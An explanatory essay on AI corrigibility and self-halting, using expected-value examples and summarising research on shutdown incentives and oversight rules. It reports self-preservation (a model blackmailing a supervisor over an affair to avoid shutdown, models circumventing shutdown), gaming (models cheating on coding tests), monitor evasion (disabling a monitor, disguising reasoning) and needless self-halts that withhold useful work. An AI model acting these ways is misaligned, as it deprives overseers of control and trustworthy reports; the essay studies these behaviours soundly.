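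The higher stakes also lower the confidence a robot needs before it should halt itself. She permits one bad action in twenty, and each of those mistakes now loses 100, so halting beats waiting once q passes about 0.66, down from 0.95. At q = 0.7 the robot should halt, even though it predicts a press with only 0.68 probability.

A harmful shutdown has the opposite effect. Suppose the robot is carrying a pan of hot soup and will drop it if it loses power. Dropping it is worth −5, whoever orders the stop. Waiting is now worth only 0.55, because she stops the robot 59 per cent of the time. Self-halting is the worst of the three moves whenever shutdown does more than 2 points of harm, as it does here. If the harm exceeds about 9.3, waiting is also worse than acting.

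A robot that knows what shutdown does needs only slightly more confidence before it halts. In the soup example, the threshold rises from 0.95 to about 0.98. The robot that wrongly believes q is 0.99 therefore still halts and drops the pan, which leaves it 5.55 worse off than if it had waited, while the robot that wrongly acts loses 2.55.

### The case for halting

If a robot's owner cannot answer, the robot has to choose between acting and halting on its own estimate, and halting is better when q is above 0.5. At the true figure of 0.6, it gets 0 by halting and −2 by acting. But an absent owner usually comes back. If the robot can postpone the action until then, and the delay loses less than 3.5, postponing is better than giving up the action. Her absence is a strong reason to halt only if the chance to act will pass before she returns.

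Delay can also be harmful. In the off-switch game it does no damage, because a robot that waits has not yet started. The argument applies to work already under way. Let w be the share of the action's effect, good or bad, that happens before she answers. At q = 0.6, her verdict is worth 5.5 more than acting without it, and a late verdict keeps only the fraction 1 − w of that. A robot that carries on while it asks therefore earns

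−2 + 5.5(1 − w) = 3.5 − 5.5w.

This is better than halting as long as w is below about 0.64. If most of the harm would come sooner, the robot should not carry on while it asks, but it could pause. A paused robot usually does no further damage and can resume if she approves. So harmful delay justifies a full shutdown only if the harm would continue during a pause, as it would if the leaking robot's pump ran whenever the power was on.

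The remaining argument is that if stopping is better for her, a robot that halts itself gives her what her command would have given her. This is true, but the robot has only its own estimate that stopping is better, and acting on that estimate often gains little. When q really is 0.99, waiting is worth −0.4, so halting gains 0.4. The gain comes from preventing bad actions she would have permitted, and with a 5 per cent error rate it can never be more than 0.5.

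Halting gains the robot that 0.4 if q is 0.99, but loses 3.5 if q is really 0.6. If q is always one of these two values when the robot reports 0.99, halting is better on average only if at least about nine in ten reports are right. With a bad outcome of −100, halting gains 4.9 when the report is right and loses 0.8 when it is wrong, so it is better on average even if 85 per cent of the reports are wrong. The argument for halting is therefore weak, however confident the robot is, unless one mistaken permission would be disastrous.

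### The case against halting

A robot that halts itself can take the decision away from the human, but she loses less than she would from an override because she can usually switch the robot on again. If she notices at once and decides with her usual accuracy, she restarts it when the action is good and leaves it off when the action is bad. This is worth 3.5 minus any loss from the restart. A self-halt that she sees and can easily undo is therefore close to asking her. It takes the decision away from her only if she doesn't notice, cannot restart the robot, or finds out too late.

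She may also want to make such decisions herself, even when the robot would decide correctly. The payoffs in the table don't include this preference. At q = 0.99 with ordinary stakes, the gain from halting is only 0.4, so a fairly weak preference would be enough to outweigh it.

The prediction may also be wrong, but the owner makes mistakes too, so the robot has to compare its own chance of error with hers. Even a correct prediction of her command can be a bad reason to halt, as in the case of the recalled food, where she needed to hear about the recall. A robot that has evidence of harm can act on that evidence, and it gains nothing by first using it to predict what she would say.

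Finally, shutdown may do harm, and a self-halt may do more harm than a commanded stop. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that it is relatively easy to give a shutdown command top priority because people can prepare for the consequences. A qualified pilot takes over from an aircraft's autopilot, and a system without an operator can go into a fail-safe state. A pilot who switches the autopilot off is ready to fly, but she may not be ready if the autopilot predicts her decision and switches itself off ten seconds early. Designers who want a robot to halt itself therefore have to make the stop safe even when nobody expects it.

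### Halts that nobody notices

The overconfident robots in the table differ in how visible their mistakes are. If the robot that believes q is 0.01 acts in 100 such cases, about 60 turn out badly, and somebody will probably complain. If the robot that believes q is 0.99 halts in all 100, its owner misses about 40 good actions, but she gives no command because there is nothing left to stop. The robot's records show 100 predicted stops, 100 halts and no objections, as they would if every forecast had been right.

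The owner cannot easily tell whether a halt was right, because an idle robot looks the same whether it halted wisely, halted needlessly or finished its work. To judge the halt, she would have to know what the robot was about to do and what it expected her to say.

A robot can make this worse by misreading her silence. Suppose she is away all day, and the robot correctly puts q at 0.6, asks about a regular task, gets no answer and halts. If it then counts not being switched back on as a press, it raises q to 0.97, above the level at which it stops asking, even though she never saw it.

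The remedy is for the robot to ask her in some of the cases where it would rather halt. Suppose it picks ten of the 100 at random. If q were 0.99, she would give permission with probability 0.059, so the robot should expect fewer than one permission in ten questions. At the true q of 0.6, the probability is 0.41, and she will give permission about four times. If q were 0.99, four or more permissions would occur in only about one in 500 sets of ten questions, so a single set can expose the error.

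By the robot's own estimate, each question loses 0.4, so all ten lose 4. In reality, the ten questions gain 35 in total. A robot that maximises its expected payoff for each action will not ask them, because it has no doubt about its forecasts and so expects only a loss. Its designers therefore have to require the questions. They should also have the robot record every self-halt and the forecast behind it, so that the human can review the record and undo any halts she disagrees with.

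### May an agent bring about its own shutdown?

Some researchers would forbid self-halts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* paraphrases one requirement from Soares and colleagues as a ban on the agent trying to press its own shutdown button or get someone else to press it. Thornley likewise wants agents that neither prevent nor cause the press. He accepts that an agent with a reason to cause the press would still be easy to shut down, but he objects that it would be less useful, particularly since it could deliberately behave in ways people dislike to get itself switched off.

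Thornley also shows why the incentive is hard to avoid. To be useful, an agent built to make money must prefer a long run in which it makes $2 to a long run in which it makes $1. Compare both with a short run in which people shut it down early. Suppose the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, even the smallest improvement to one option would make it prefer that option.

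- If it is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it prefers the $2 run to the short one. It then has a reason to prevent an early shutdown.
- If it is indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it prefers the short run to the $1 one. It then has a reason to cause an early shutdown.

Adding long runs worth $3, $4 and so on does not help, because at most one of them can tie with the short run. Thornley instead gives up completeness. His agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, and slightly improving one of them doesn't create a preference. Similarly, he argues, an extra dollar of salary would not sway a person choosing between careers as an accountant and a clown. Such an agent will not give up anything to change when it is shut down, so people only need to make sure that causing or preventing a shutdown always requires a small sacrifice. If the agent predicted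 a shutdown, even a warranted one, it would not make that sacrifice to halt itself early.

An experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation* supports the worry about agents that seek correction. Its agent moves around a grid and earns reward for picking fruit, whether ripe or unripe. Picking unripe fruit under supervision triggers a signal that makes the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. When the designers added a large reward for being changed in this way, the agent often ignored ripe fruit right beside it and went after the supervised unripe fruit to trigger the signal.

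*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, which drops the ban on causing shutdown, also argues that a request can change what an agent prefers. A dog that has picked up something disgusting prefers to eat it until its owner tells it to drop it, and then it prefers to drop it. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until it takes a shutdown request as a warning of catastrophe, and it may then want the shutdown enough to cause it.

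That argument gives much less support to halting on a predicted stop, because a forecast of a request is not new evidence.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also objects to what agents like Thornley's give up. It discusses work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to be neutral about how long they run. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and uses the extra time to collect a second coin. A neutral agent chooses the short run half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. Training an agent to be neutral about when it stops can therefore make it end its work early when nobody has asked it to or would want it to.

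Thornley is mostly worried about an agent whose goal makes shutdown attractive for its own sake, while *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is mostly concerned with one that would do great harm by carrying on. A complete ban on uncommanded halts deals with the attraction to shutdown but would also keep the leaking robot running all night. A small penalty for each uncommanded halt, say 1 point, would separate the cases better. At q = 0.99 and with ordinary stakes, halting is then worth −1 and waiting −0.4, so the robot waits. With a bad outcome of −100, waiting is worth −4.9, so the robot still halts. The penalty doesn't correct a wrong forecast, and it faces the difficulty Hadfield-Menell raised, that the designer has to list everything that counts as a robot shutting itself down.

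### Ranking the command above the task

Two proposals from 2025 write the ban on uncommanded shutdown into the robot's objectives. In the game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the robot learns whether the human has ordered a shutdown and then has four moves:

- **DoN** ("do nothing"): keep to the default action and follow the command as given.
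- **BLOCK**: choose an action and stay on.
- **CAUSE**: choose an action and shut down.
- **DEF**: leave the choice among the other three to her.

The paper sets three requirements. The robot must never choose BLOCK when she has ordered a shutdown, and never choose CAUSE when she has not. The value of being on or off must also be independent of the task, like the value of an emergency stop. The robot's utility is then the sum of one number for being on or off and another for the task. Proposition 6 states that such a robot can meet the first two requirements only if the number for being on or off depends on her command. If being on always scored higher, the robot would sometimes block a shutdown, and if being off always scored higher, it would sometimes cause one. The robot therefore has to get a bonus for whichever state she has asked for.

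The bonus also has to be large enough. If a task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 15 makes obeying a shutdown command worth more than finishing one task. But three tasks could be worth 30, and the robot would then block the shutdown to finish them. Enough tasks can outweigh any finite bonus, while an infinite bonus makes every obedient option infinitely good, so the robot can't rank those options by usefulness. The paper instead uses a lexicographic utility, under which the robot first compares options by whether they match the command and considers the task only to choose among those that do.

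A robot built this way never shuts itself down on a prediction. When she has given no command, it ranks every option that includes shutdown below every option that does not, whatever q is and however bad the outcome. It can still decline to do what it expects her to stop. The off-switch game treats "do nothing" and "switch off" as a single move, but this game separates them, so the robot can take a harmless default action and stay on. The ban is harmful only when staying on is itself the problem, as with the leaking robot's pump.

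The paper also describes how a robot could accidentally learn to shut itself down. Suppose it learns the human's whole utility function from a record of her choices that omits whether she had ordered a shutdown each time. It will then learn to favor whichever state, on or off, she preferred more often. If she wanted it off in most of the examples, it will turn itself off even when she wants it on. The paper therefore advises designers to build in the part of the utility function that concerns the shutdown command and let the robot learn only the part that concerns the task.

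The paper's remarks on strict rules suggest why giving a predicted stop the same top rank as a received command would fail. Every car journey carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all. Nearly every action also carries some chance that the human will want to stop it. A robot that put minimizing this chance first would probably do nothing useful, however large the benefit of the task. A received command either has arrived or has not, so the robot can obey it strictly and still work the rest of the time.

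*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five objectives. The highest gives the robot +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting without her and −1 for switching itself off. The others, in descending order, are keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights on these objectives are far enough apart that no gain on the task could make up for failing to wait. Under Theorem 1, the robot waits whenever it can.

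In the running example, both of the overconfident robots would then wait and earn 3.5, because their beliefs about q no longer affect the choice. But waiting is worse than halting when a robot is confident and right. At a true q of 0.99, waiting is worth −0.4 with ordinary stakes and −4.9 with a bad outcome of −100, while halting would be worth 0. The theorem also holds for error-prone humans, so the robot would wait even for someone who decides by tossing a coin. A separate result guarantees that the human benefits on average, but it assumes vigilance and caution, as *Human Control* does.

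The ranking is also of little help when the house is empty. If the robot cannot wait, acting and self-halting both score −1 on the highest objective, so the choice between them depends on the lower objectives.

### Four rules

Designers can choose among at least four rules for a robot whose work is already under way:

1. **Halt on prediction.** The robot switches itself off when it expects a stop.
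2. **Pause and ask.** It suspends the work when it expects a stop, and her answer takes effect.
3. **Continue until told.** It ignores its forecasts and stops when she says so.
4. **Binding stop.** It always obeys a received stop, and treats a predicted one only as grounds to pause and ask.

Suppose again that the true q is 0.6 and she errs 5 per cent of the time. She is watching, a fifth of the action's effect happens before she can step in, and a pause lowers the payoff by 0.5. Suppose also that under "halt on prediction" and "pause and ask", the robot follows its own estimate if she gives a stop command it did not expect.

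| Rule | Robot believes q = 0.99 | Robot believes q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt on prediction | 0 | −2 |
| Pause and ask | 3.0 | −2 |
| Continue until told | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Binding stop | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Halting and asking both depend on the robot predicting a stop command. A robot that wrongly expects no command does neither, and then overrides the command when it comes. In that case, only rules that require the robot to obey a stop command it receives protect the human.

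Halting on a predicted shutdown command is the best rule when nobody can answer, or when the human's mistakes would be disastrous. It requires forecasts that are well calibrated about harm to her, not just accurate about her commands. Shutting down must also do no damage, and people need some way to find out about needless halts.

Pausing to ask the human makes sense only if the robot can safely suspend its work and she is within reach and understands the question. The value of her answer must also exceed what is lost by pausing.

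*The Oversight Game* gives an example of such a robot learning when to ask. At each step the agent either acts alone or asks, and at the same moment the human either trusts it or oversees it. If it asks and she oversees, she can replace its action or switch it off. In one simulation, the agent's original route to its goal ran through lava. The simulated human did not know where the goal was and could only pick at random among moves that avoided the lava. Even so, the agent learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and the human learned to oversee it in the same places. The agent reached the goal without entering the lava.

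The human in this game can stop the robot only if it asks first. The paper excludes unrequested interventions so it can study what makes an agent willing to defer when forcing it to would be impractical or impossible. The human is therefore unprotected in the right-hand column of the table, where the robot sees no reason to ask.

**Continuing until told** requires the least from the robot but relies most heavily on the human, who has to be watching, recognise the problem and intervene before most of the damage is done. If she is away, the rule is worth −2 whatever the robot believes.

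**The binding stop** requires everything that pausing and asking does. The stop must also work when the robot's model is wrong, as a hard-coded one would, and the robot must have no reason to avoid situations in which the human could use it.

The rule must also specify the effect of permission, since a robot at q = 0.99 that follows its own estimate will halt even if she says "carry on". With ordinary stakes, it is sensible to have the robot carry on when she permits it. If the bad outcome is valued at −100, the designer could require permission from more than one person. By the robot's estimate, going ahead would be better than halting only after three independent permissions, each with a 5 per cent error rate.

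When the human is there to answer, the binding stop is the best general rule of the four, because it does at least as well as the others whichever way the robot is mistaken. When she is away, a robot that expects a stop should stay paused. This scores 0.5 less than halting here, but it lets her decide when she returns. The robot should switch itself off only if staying on would continue to do harm, and it should record why it did so.

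### What experiments have tested

No agent stops because it inferred an unvoiced objection in the experiments in *Corrigibility Transformation* and *The Oversight Game*, or in those that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reviews. The closest experiments examine what agents do when they know or work out that a shutdown is coming.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a test by Lynch and colleagues in which a language model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to switch it off at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the supervisor's affair unless the shutdown was cancelled, rather than halting early. In another test, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown and kept answering 88 to 95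 per cent of the time. When instructed to allow the shutdown, two of the three almost always did, but the third still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Neither test gave the models evidence that their work was harmful, so the results don't show how they would respond to a warranted shutdown.

*Corrigibility Transformation* tests a way of changing an agent's goal so that it accepts shutdown. The new goal scores each action by the reward it would bring if the agent could refuse any shutdown, then adds a small bonus for not refusing. An expected shutdown therefore doesn't affect what the agent does until the shutdown arrives. Three language models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read each model's reasoning and would shut the model down before it produced any code if the reasoning showed that it meant to cheat.

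| | Original goal, monitor can be disabled | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 87% | 92% |
| Disabled the monitor | 73% | 1% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17% | 0.1% |

With the transformed goal, the models almost entirely stopped trying to escape the monitor, but they kept cheating, and the monitor caught nearly every attempt. They followed the goal, which is to continue until told to stop. They accepted being stopped, but they did not give up cheating beforehand, even though they had every reason to expect that it would get them stopped.

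To test self-halting directly, experimenters would need an agent that sees signs of an objection, such as a frown or a half-finished complaint, and can halt, ask or carry on. They would also have to make it ask in a random share of the cases where it would have halted, because otherwise they couldn't tell its needless halts from its good ones.
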